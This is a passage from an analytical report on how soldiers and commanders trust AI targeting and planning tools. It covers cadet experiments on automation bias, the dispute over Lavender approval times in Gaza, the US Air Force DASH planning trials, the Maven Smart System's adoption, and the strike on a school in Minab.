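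This matters because a cadet who had the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed would be counted as rejecting its advice. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. For all 229 coded rejections to be real, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of those rounds. If they were as accurate as during practice, they started with the wrong answer in only 23% of them, and real rejections made up at most about 12% of the 516 rounds. For civilians, the same estimate is at most 24%. These limits are rough because accuracy may have been lower in the test than during practice. Even so, the study is much better evidence about misuse than about disuse.

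Rejecting the advice was also a good policy in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was no better than a coin toss. By the standard of Dzindolet and colleagues, a cadet who was right 77% of the time should have ignored it, though participants had no obvious way of knowing that the advice was random.

Cadets took testing into account, changing 8.5% of their answers when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was not. It made little difference whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5%) or a person (6.1%). Civilians changed their answers about equally often whether the adviser was well tested (11.7%) or not (11.4%).

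Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. Taking account of testing is sensible, and a non-expert commander can use a short statement about it without understanding the model. But in the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not check, and a false or outdated claim might have influenced them just as much.

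Overall trust scores did not predict the difference in behaviour, as cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their specific opinions differed more. Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by seven points.

### Did training make the difference?

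Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The academy selects its cadets, and the cadets choose a military career, so the groups would have differed even before any training. The cadets were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians, and more of them studied science or engineering. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small bonus in a course.

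Skill at the task could also explain the difference between the groups. Guessing would score 50%, and the civilians scored only 52% in practice, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes to AI and AI background. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the adjustment cannot account for unmeasured differences.

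The same analysis provides little evidence that knowing about AI protects people from bad advice. Cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, and civilians scored 0.25. But once the model accounted for group, people with higher scores did not make significantly fewer errors.

Horowitz and Kahn had earlier found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their ability. A short AI course could therefore increase misuse before further study reduces it. West Point could test this by randomly choosing half of a new class to take an AI course first, then giving everyone the aircraft task before the other half starts the course.

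Even a successful course might reduce only one kind of error. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Such errors are a serious risk with a planning tool, which may omit a threat.

### Australian cadets and labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy in the role of a gunner. From a shelter 500 metres away, each cadet used a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, and for each clip they either clicked to shoot or let it end. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

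In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels imitating those of Athena AI, an existing object-recognition system, and some of these labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. In the cabin clips, the object in the person's hands mattered much more. The researchers' estimates imply that in the clearer footage, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of those errors. However, the published model estimates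 a single label effect across rifles and cameras, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the camera clips.

The study also had limited statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. In the clearer cabin footage, cadets made the right decision in about 70% of average clips. Allowing for the usual margin of error, correct labels could have lowered this to 61% or raised it to 78%. In the blurrier footage, where help from a detector might be most valuable, cadets were right in about 47% of average clips, and correct labels could have moved this to anywhere from 36% to 64%. A change to either end of these ranges would matter a great deal in combat. Halving the margins of error would take about four times as many cadets.

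Cadets already decided correctly about 95% of the time in the clips of people walking past, so labels could hardly have improved their results. The experiment therefore rules out very large effects in some conditions but does not show that the labels had no effect.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and think the warning may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. They also suggest that people prefer to rely on their own eyes rather than an unfamiliar tool, even if they believe the tool is probably accurate. The warning did not tell cadets how often the labels were wrong or in what kind of footage, so they could not tell which labels deserved attention. An experiment could test whether more specific information helps by giving one group the general warning and another the detector's error rates for clear and blurred footage.

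### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what participants had to decide, what was at stake and what they could check for themselves.

| | Israeli personnel | West Point cadets | Australian cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to approve a strike | Whether an aircraft is friendly | Whether to shoot a person |
| Stakes in the scenario | Civilians may die | A wrong identification | A colleague or an innocent person may die |
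| Independent evidence | Only the intelligence in the scenario | A picture and a guide to the features | Video of the person |
| Main measure | Approval, compared with human advice | Changes of answer after advice | Right and wrong decisions |
| Result | Less willing to act on machine advice | Little difference between machine and human advice | No detectable effect of machine labels |

Part of the difference may come from whether people could check the advice. The Australian cadets could watch the person's hands, so a label added little to what they thought they could see for themselves. The American cadets could compare an aircraft with the guide, but they had only a few seconds and an obscured picture, so advice sometimes changed their minds. Israeli participants who saw only a recommendation could not check the target themselves, which may be why source data made a difference.

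People who can check a machine's advice may still make a bad decision, as the Australian clips with cameras show. More time would help only if people used it to look at something informative. Ten seconds may be enough to compare a wing with a drawing, but not to read the intelligence behind a suspected militant's name.

High stakes probably contributed to the Israeli participants' caution, since the gap was largest when many civilians were at risk. But high stakes cannot fully explain it, because the Australian cadets also faced a life-or-death decision and showed no detectable response to the labels. The Australian researchers did not compare the labels with advice from a person, so their cadets might have ignored a human spotter too.

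None of the experiments reproduced months of work with a tool that is nearly always right, and a cadet who sees ten aircraft has no time to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Participants also had a specific recommendation or label to judge. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a different risk, that AI narrows the options before a commander realises anyone has made a choice. A commander choosing between plans may depend on the file as much as the Israeli participants did, and cannot judge a plan that the software has already discarded. Source data for the remaining plans would not show that another had been removed.

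### The dispute over approval times in Gaza

The Israeli experiment seems to conflict with reports that officers in Gaza approved machine-generated targets within seconds. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

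Fortune (2024) summarised further claims from the report, including that Lavender's list contained as many as 37,000 people and that intelligence officers knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify these accounts because the sources were unnamed. If a 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking that a target was male would have caught few of those errors.

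The Israeli military rejects this description. In a reply preserved by the AI Incident Database, it denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and says analysts must examine each target independently. A military spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) called Lavender a database to help human analysts, and said an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, adds that military lawyers must sign off too. In a statement it updated in October 2026, Israel's military (IDF, 2024) still presents its tools as support for intelligence analysis.

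Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute what happened to the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept, citing a Washington Post investigation. That article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes analysts vetting recommendations from another system, Gospel, before a senior officer adds them to a bank of targets. This is evidence that the process had several steps, but not of how long each took or whether every unit followed them.

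Retellings have also made the reports broader. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes the 20-second figure to "intelligence officers", although in Longreads it comes from one person describing his own work. In November 2026, Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) still described targets as "approved in seconds". But another source also supports the claim of hurried review. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

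The military's directives are evidence of what officers were supposed to do, and the anonymous accounts are evidence of what some of them did. Both could be accurate if practice varied between units, or if someone else had examined the target for longer before a 20-second approval. But they conflict directly on whether every target was independently examined. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution in The National (2024) because the Israeli military had not given outsiders access to its systems.

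Ben Daniel notes that the army had announced attacks on 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war, or about 430 a day. Reviewing each target for half an hour would have taken about 215 hours of work a day, which 18 analysts could do in 12-hour shifts. A large military could find that many analysts, but the figures do not show whether this one did, or whether half an hour was enough. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that the tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined each recommendation.

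Reluctant officers may still approve targets quickly if their superiors expect it. According to the +972 report, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence. Ben Daniel recounts that two days into the war, after the army had struck 1,500 targets, the prime minister demanded to know why it had not struck 5,000. Participants in the experiment did not face that pressure, and they knew researchers were watching. If the reports are right, officers approved targets quickly largely because of organisational policy, as in the Patriot cases. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's bias from a procedure that tells operators to trust a system too much.

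More time for each approval would not solve every problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and an officer who studied the file for an hour might not discover these flaws. Shereshevsky also warns that an AI system might produce 50 targets a day where human analysts would find 100 in a year, which could greatly increase the destruction even if every strike were lawful.

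System records could resolve much of the dispute about approval times, as the *Vincennes* tapes did for the airliner's altitude. Investigators would need to know how long officers kept each file open, which sources they read and how many recommendations they rejected. They would also need to check a sample of approved targets against other evidence, because an officer can spend 20 minutes on a file and still approve the wrong person.

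## The US Air Force trials of machine-made plans

The soldiers and cadets in those experiments judged one target at a time. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been running two-week trials of software that writes plans, often many at once. The trials are called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build prototypes in Las Vegas, and battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, test them in a simulated battle. Each trial covers one part of a model that divides command into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. The plans are much smaller than an army staff's. A plan might set out how to strike a single target or move aircraft to another base, and a crew has minutes to write it.

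### The three trials of 2025

In the first trial, the tools had to work out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. Four companies and a military coding team took part, along with American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official press release, reports that the crews first worked without the tools and then used them in similar scenarios. With the tools, average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate "on par with human error". Because every crew worked unaided first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

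The second trial, in July 2025, tested software that recommends the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team built the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was again about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

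In the third trial, in September 2025, the software had to write complete plans, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, routes and timing. Six companies and one military team again took part. The American, Canadian and British operators included junior and senior people, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes the results from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials. The software wrote plans in under a minute, and the best systems' plans were 97% viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

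### Two more trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks, using tools that suggested actions, matched weapons to them and built the full plan. Six companies and one military team supplied the software, and members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six with the tool (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one officer's account, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was continuing, and described only "initial trends" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

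Each run linked tools from three companies, so an early error could spoil the results of every later step. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. The crew saw the same interface whichever company's software was running, which made the tools easier to use but could also stop a crew from learning that one was weaker than the others.

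In the next trial, in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate plans quickly, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). A Space Force member led the crew, and software showed operators and vendors each run's progress in real time. Henley quotes Ohlund saying that the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judges will find it harder to sort plans for such problems into viable and unviable. Henley gives no viability figures for either of the 2026 trials.

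### What the 97% figure measures

The gap between 97% and 48% is the most impressive result of the series, but its meaning depends on who judged the plans and how. Henley does not name the judges, list their criteria, say how many plans they rated, or say whether they knew which plans came from software.

Ohlund did say that the software took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and the route. The judges may have used a similar list. If so, the software teams had an advantage, because Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the organisers had held several sessions to teach companies about the requirements and expected outputs. The battle managers may have had other ideas about what makes a good plan.

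Knowing the source of a plan could have biased the judges in either direction. Some operators began the third trial sceptical of AI and might have marked its plans down. In the May 2026 trial, the operators served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them, which would make it awkward to fail a plan. The Air Force could avoid both problems by putting every plan into the same format and giving it to judges who had not seen it written.

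A viable plan may still be a poor one if, for example, it uses up scarce missiles on a minor target. The judges may also have rated plans as viable that needed some repair. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. If the judges counted such plans as viable, a commander should expect to finish many viable plans by hand.

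The comparison is also between the best machine and typical human performance. Suppose all seven tools are equally good, each producing a viable plan 90% of the time, and the judges rate 30 plans from each. Luck alone will give the best of the seven a score of about 97% on average. Luck could not explain the whole gap of 49 percentage points, but Henley gives no figure for the average tool, which might have done much worse than the best one. Reporting the best result can be justified because the Air Force would presumably buy the best tool, but it would first need to test that tool again on new problems. The companies in the second trial also stayed anonymous at the Air Force's request. If that practice continues, commanders will not be able to find out how a particular product scored.

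The human score may have been unusually low. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes a complex, multi-service scenario that Air Force training does not typically cover. Battle managers might do much better on familiar air missions, or with a space or cyber specialist beside them. The result is reasonable evidence that such crews need help with unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that the software would beat a team of trained specialists.

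Finally, the judges rated plans for a simulated battle that left out some of what makes real plans fail. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trial, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports a broader limitation. Eliahu Niewood, who heads the Air Force's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real combat, is "not something we really know how to incorporate" into war games.

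### A general's account of flawed plans

The second trial produced the clearest public description of how machine-made plans can fail. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, told reporters that the software had generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For instance, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would block its view. He expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and said two weeks had not been long enough to build in "the checks and balances".

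The press release on the same trial quotes a colonel who said it had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The tone is very different from the general's, but the facts are compatible. If 70% of a tool's recommendations are valid, 1,800 out of every 6,000 are not. The release compares the software's accuracy with that of people without giving either figure. In the third trial, fewer than half of the people's plans passed. If people did as badly in the second, the software could have matched them and still produced many plans that would fail. This is only a possibility, because the two trials set different tasks.

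In the general's example, the software left out the cloud but invented nothing, since the weapon and the target were both real. The War Zone's headline uses the word "hallucination" for the problem, though the term usually means that a model has invented something. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in the third trial, which is encouraging but does not show that the tools had stopped leaving things out.

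An omission can also affect every plan at once. If three officers plan separately, one of them may remember the weather. A program that does not account for weather could propose infrared weapons in all ten of its plans, and a commander might wrongly take the similarity as confirmation.

### How long it takes to check ten plans

Faster planning helps only if the crew still saves time after checking the plans. Suppose people need 19 minutes to write three plans and software needs one minute to write ten. An officer then takes three minutes to check each plan for fuel, timing, weapons, weather and permission to strike.

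| How the crew works | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write three plans; one officer checks them all | 19 min | 9 min | 28 min |
| Software writes ten; one officer checks them all | 1 min | 30 min | 31 min |
| Software writes ten; two officers check five each | 1 min | 15 min | 16 min |
| Software writes ten; one officer checks the commander's three favourites | 1 min | 9 min | 10 min |

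The software saves 18 minutes of writing, but one officer takes 21 minutes longer to check its ten plans than to check the three human plans, so the crew ends up three minutes slower. To finish in the same time as with human plans, the officer would have to check each plan in 2.7 minutes. However, at the rates in the third trial, the crew could expect nearly ten viable plans from the software and only one or two from people.

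A crew that needs only one workable plan can stop checking as soon as a plan passes. If 97% of the plans are viable, this takes about four minutes, including the minute of writing. Even at 70% it takes little more than five. The crew therefore keeps most of the time saved if the commander wants one sound plan quickly, but not if the commander wants to compare all ten. These estimates assume that faults are independent. If cloud has ruined every plan, checking them one by one wastes half an hour, but an officer who first asks whether the software considered the weather can reject all ten at once.

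The trials' results suggest that people account for much of the planning time. The software alone was about 400 times as fast per plan in the second trial, but crews using tools were about seven times as fast in the first and, by Sochia's account, five or six times as fast in May 2026. The tasks differed, but crews also need time to read, discuss and choose, so a commander should expect a speedup closer to the smaller figures.

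Nobody could check 6,000 solutions during a battle, since even at ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours. The software therefore has to select a few to show. Ohlund describes a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the computer recommends, prioritises and sequences the options, and the person makes some final decisions. The computer's ranking can then matter more than the commander's choice among the top plans.

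Better software would also make checking its plans duller. If 97% of the plans were viable, only about one in 33 would be bad, and a complacent officer might miss it.

### Catching a plan that only reads well

Suppose the software proposes that two fighters leave a northern airfield at 13:10, refuel over the coast at 13:40 and destroy a missile launcher at 14:15 with infrared-guided missiles, while another aircraft jams a nearby radar. The plan will fail even though it is specific and its steps are in a sensible order, and a commander could see why from a short list of the conditions it depends on.

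| What must be true | What the software used | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| The missile's sensor has a clear view of the launcher | Not considered | Solid cloud below the fighters until 17:00 |
| A tanker is free at 13:40 | Tanker schedule from 06:00 | Tanker delayed until 14:30 |
| The jamming aircraft is in range | Its position at 12:50 | No change |
| The rules of engagement allow the strike | Rules issued yesterday | No change |

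"Not considered" is the most useful entry in this table, but the software cannot be relied on to supply it, because a program with no data on cloud may not mention cloud at all. Weapons specialists would therefore have to list the conditions for each type of mission in advance. A separate program could then fill in the latest information and compare times and fuel, which would cut the officer's three minutes considerably. Asking a language model to defend its own plan would be a poor substitute, given that the CAE and Dstl assistant confidently placed an entrance in the water.

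Any such list will be incomplete. It would cover the cloud and the late tanker, but probably not a launcher that turned out to be a decoy, so an experienced officer should still ask what the enemy might do to spoil the plan. The commander also needs to know how many plans the software discarded and why, and how the current version has performed on this type of mission. Developers in these trials kept changing their software in response to the operators' comments, so an early score may not apply to the final product.

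### Whether airmen should trust the software

Nguyen's trust grew during the third trial because the tools were easy to use, saved time and provided a good starting point. The first two reasons have little to do with whether a plan will work. The third is closer to calibrated trust, since Nguyen expected to improve the plans before using them. Henley also reports that the tools in the first trial required minimal training, but people can learn to operate a tool in minutes without learning when it fails.

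The Air Force also has to deal with disuse. The War Zone describes an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would put him in danger. It cites a Pentagon official who said in 2025 that less than 2% of the department's three million workers used AI in their jobs. That figure is weak evidence of distrust, because many of the others may have had no suitable tool.

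Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has argued for relying more on machines. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports a remark he made that July comparing machines with human operators. Days later, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reported his view that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. The two positions are compatible if exercises show where the machine does better. But crews who practise in a simulation without realistic weather may learn to trust a tool that will fail under cloud.

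The Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1, as ExecutiveGov summarises it, warns that AI lacks sensitivity to context and that some high-risk uses will require human judgement. But the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, from April 2026, calls for an urgent move from deliberate experimentation to use across the organisation. An officer under pressure to adopt a tool quickly may have less time to learn what it omits.

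In September 2026, Tucker reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans depended on airmen's trust, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Doctrine could aim for calibrated trust instead of comfort by stating which machine-made plans need a second check and who must do it. Permissions could stop an agent from sending orders to aircraft before that check.

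Training has received the most attention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* reports that Chief Master Sergeant Wolfe, the service's most senior enlisted leader, promised to bring everyone to a baseline of AI literacy, though with no clear start date. In August, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) described a RAND proposal for short certificates that airmen could build up over time. General courses may help, but the West Point results give little reason to expect knowledge of AI alone to protect people from bad advice.

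The DASH trials could provide more specific training. Organisers could plant an error in one plan in ten, by having it use an infrared weapon under a cloudy sky, then record how many crews noticed and how long they took. Henley reports how fast the crews and their tools worked, but not how often a crew caught a faulty plan.

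## The Maven Smart System in daily use

The Maven Smart System puts military data on one map, helps users find and choose targets, and passes approved orders to the units that fire. Its prime contractor is the US software company Palantir. Maven has tens of thousands of users, and US forces have relied on it in war, whereas the Air Force's planning tools were prototypes whose bad plans did no harm outside the simulation. Soldiers in one Army corps learned where Maven fails by helping to build it, but most of today's users have not had that chance.

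### From data to an order

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described its screen as "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots on a map give details such as a location's elevation and coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how a target moves through the software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* includes an account of Maven's use in that war by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

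| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and unit positions | Choose which algorithms to run on the data |
| Detect | Highlights objects in images that may be targets | Check the images and remove anything that is not a valid target |
| Match | Identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests an approach and weapons | Choose or dismiss the target |
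| Order | Sends the target's details and the order to fire | Approve the strike first |
| Assess | Stores reports of the damage | Examine the results |

In the Army's version, Maven connects directly to the system that controls artillery, so a fire order goes out automatically once a person approves it. As in the Patriot F/A-18 case, that person needs to know this.

By March 2026, Maven also worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Defense One (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and simplifies the operator's tasks, but does not itself recommend targets. Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed.

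### A poor first test

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted to use AI to connect intelligence more closely with operations. XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, was willing to work with him and first tried Maven in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test did not go especially well, though Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven, said it showed "the art of the possible". Probasco quotes one soldier's early verdict on AI for artillery, which was an expletive followed by "don't work".

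Soldiers and engineers then improved the software in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan set goals, the engineers made changes, and soldiers tried them in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part. Managers sometimes gave several the same task to compare their approaches, and could drop or add companies. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets and did not hold the team to a fixed list of features.

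By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. According to General John Cogbill of the corps, quoted in MeriTalk (2024), the exercises originally aimed to find possible targets with AI and pass them digitally to a shooter. C4ISRNet reported that passing a target to a shooter by then took less than a minute.

Other services and NATO members joined the exercises, and Kurilla brought parts of Maven to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026 all US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that direct operations, had licences for it, though this does not show how much each command used it. CSET's *Coalition Operations* describes Maven as broadly deployed across US commands.

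Maven is also becoming harder to avoid. The Pentagon decided to make it a formal program of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). That status brings more secure funding. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. With fewer systems, users have less data to reconcile, but they may have fewer chances to notice that two sources disagree.

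Since July 2026, all Marine units have had to report their operations through a tool inside Maven. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) explains that Marines enter structured data points instead of writing a narrative. This gives commanders an up-to-date picture sooner. However, Marines need a place on the form to record doubt. Without one, a building they would once have described as "looked empty, but we could not get close" will appear on the dashboard as empty.

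### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 staff with a cell of about 20. The 2003 cell handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq and has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Maven's supporters often cite this comparison.

This claim concerns efficiency and does not establish how often either cell chose the wrong target or how many civilians died as a result. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the corps refined Maven through exercises with practice targets. Exercise organisers know what each practice target is, so nobody has to check whether civilians have moved into it.

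The figure of 20 also leaves out people who worked elsewhere, such as the engineers who maintained the software. The comparison does not separate the contribution of AI from that of better systems for sharing data and handling requests. Before Maven, the Army's fire-support staff had no easy access to much satellite data, and they requested and granted permission to fire by hand. Fixing those two problems would have saved a great deal of labour even without image recognition.

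Army leaders hope Maven will eventually support 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In a cell of 2,000, each person would have two hours. In 72 seconds an analyst might confirm that a picture shows a tank, but would struggle to find out who now uses a building that another analyst identified years ago.

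### Learning when to switch it off

Soldiers in the corps learned to trust Maven partly by seeing some of its algorithms fail. Some noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it in different conditions. Operators also disabled algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. Lee and See would call this trust with high specificity, because the operators stopped relying on one function without giving up on the whole system. They could do this without understanding the algorithm's weights, but they needed to see its output beside evidence they could judge themselves and to have a way to turn it off.

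Company engineers made this easier by working beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments. They taught soldiers to use the software and noted which features the soldiers found useful or frustrating. Another company, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously, which provided a check beyond the soldiers' impressions.

Probasco's account draws on interviews with people who worked on Maven and on observation of an exercise in June 2023. The interviewees had reason to be proud of the system, and the study did not measure how often they accepted wrong output or rejected good output. The account is reasonable evidence that some operators noticed failures, but it does not show that they noticed most of them.

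The approach is also difficult to extend to 20,000 people. Few can have an engineer beside them, and someone who joins after five years of development has not seen the early failures. Frequent updates can make a soldier's knowledge outdated, for example if developers have since fixed an algorithm that failed in snow last winter.

Courses have to fill some of the gap. In March 2026 the Army began adding Maven to its command training. It told its staff college to include the system in the core curriculum for mid-career officers, and it developed other in-person and online courses. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a training event for more than 100 people, with one version for general users and another for developers. Neither the centre nor Terrill says how long the courses are or whether they include examples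 of Maven's mistakes.

### NATO's "frozen middle"

NATO first used its own version of Maven in an exercise in May 2025. Full security approval took a year, compared with up to 18 months for accreditation on US networks, according to CSET. NATO declared the system fully operational in June 2026, and it now has more than 10,000 users, as SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports.

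Colonel Arnel David, the US officer who directs the project, says that admirals and generals support it. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, he blames the remaining resistance on "my peers", who tell him they will stick with PowerPoint, an attitude he calls dangerous. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staffs who plan air strikes with slides and spreadsheets struggle to keep copies consistent, and an outdated copy can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly forces.

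David, whose job is to win over officers who resist Maven, gives no figures for how many resist or for their reasons. An officer who keeps using slides out of habit when Maven would do better is a case of disuse. Another may have found errors in Maven and want to check its output by hand. Middle-ranking staff do much of the detailed work, so they are well placed to notice a bad entry. NATO could learn from their objections if it recorded them before trying to overcome them.

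Some distrust has little to do with how the software works. CSET reports political backlash in allied countries over contracts with US technology companies, and growing doubts about American support. Explaining target recommendations better would not settle either concern. NATO has responded to the backlash over contracts by stressing that it owns its data and controls software updates.

According to Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's AI chief, NATO can tag an image if the country that supplied it does not allow others to use it for targeting. The tag keeps the image out of Maven's targeting workflow, so users cannot select it by mistake, even if they forget the restriction. Someone has to apply the tag correctly, but it is then more effective than a warning, which a busy officer can dismiss.

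### Speed in the war against Iran

US and Israeli forces began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He added that AI tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". By late March the Trump administration had reported strikes on 11,000 targets, nearly 400 a day.

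Faster software makes the remaining human work look like the main delay to a commander. Suppose it takes four hours to prepare a strike, including 30 minutes to check that the target is still what the file describes. If software cuts everything else to one minute, the check takes 30 of the remaining 31 minutes, up from an eighth of the total time. A commander who wants to go faster then has almost nothing else to cut.

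Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of this kind of pressure. They also suggest that people may check less because they assume the software has already compared its sources. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute that Terrill quotes, is more optimistic, saying Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is possible if commanders spend some of the time they save on verification, but the software does not guarantee that they will.

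### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 deaths, most of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame or formally released the investigation's findings.

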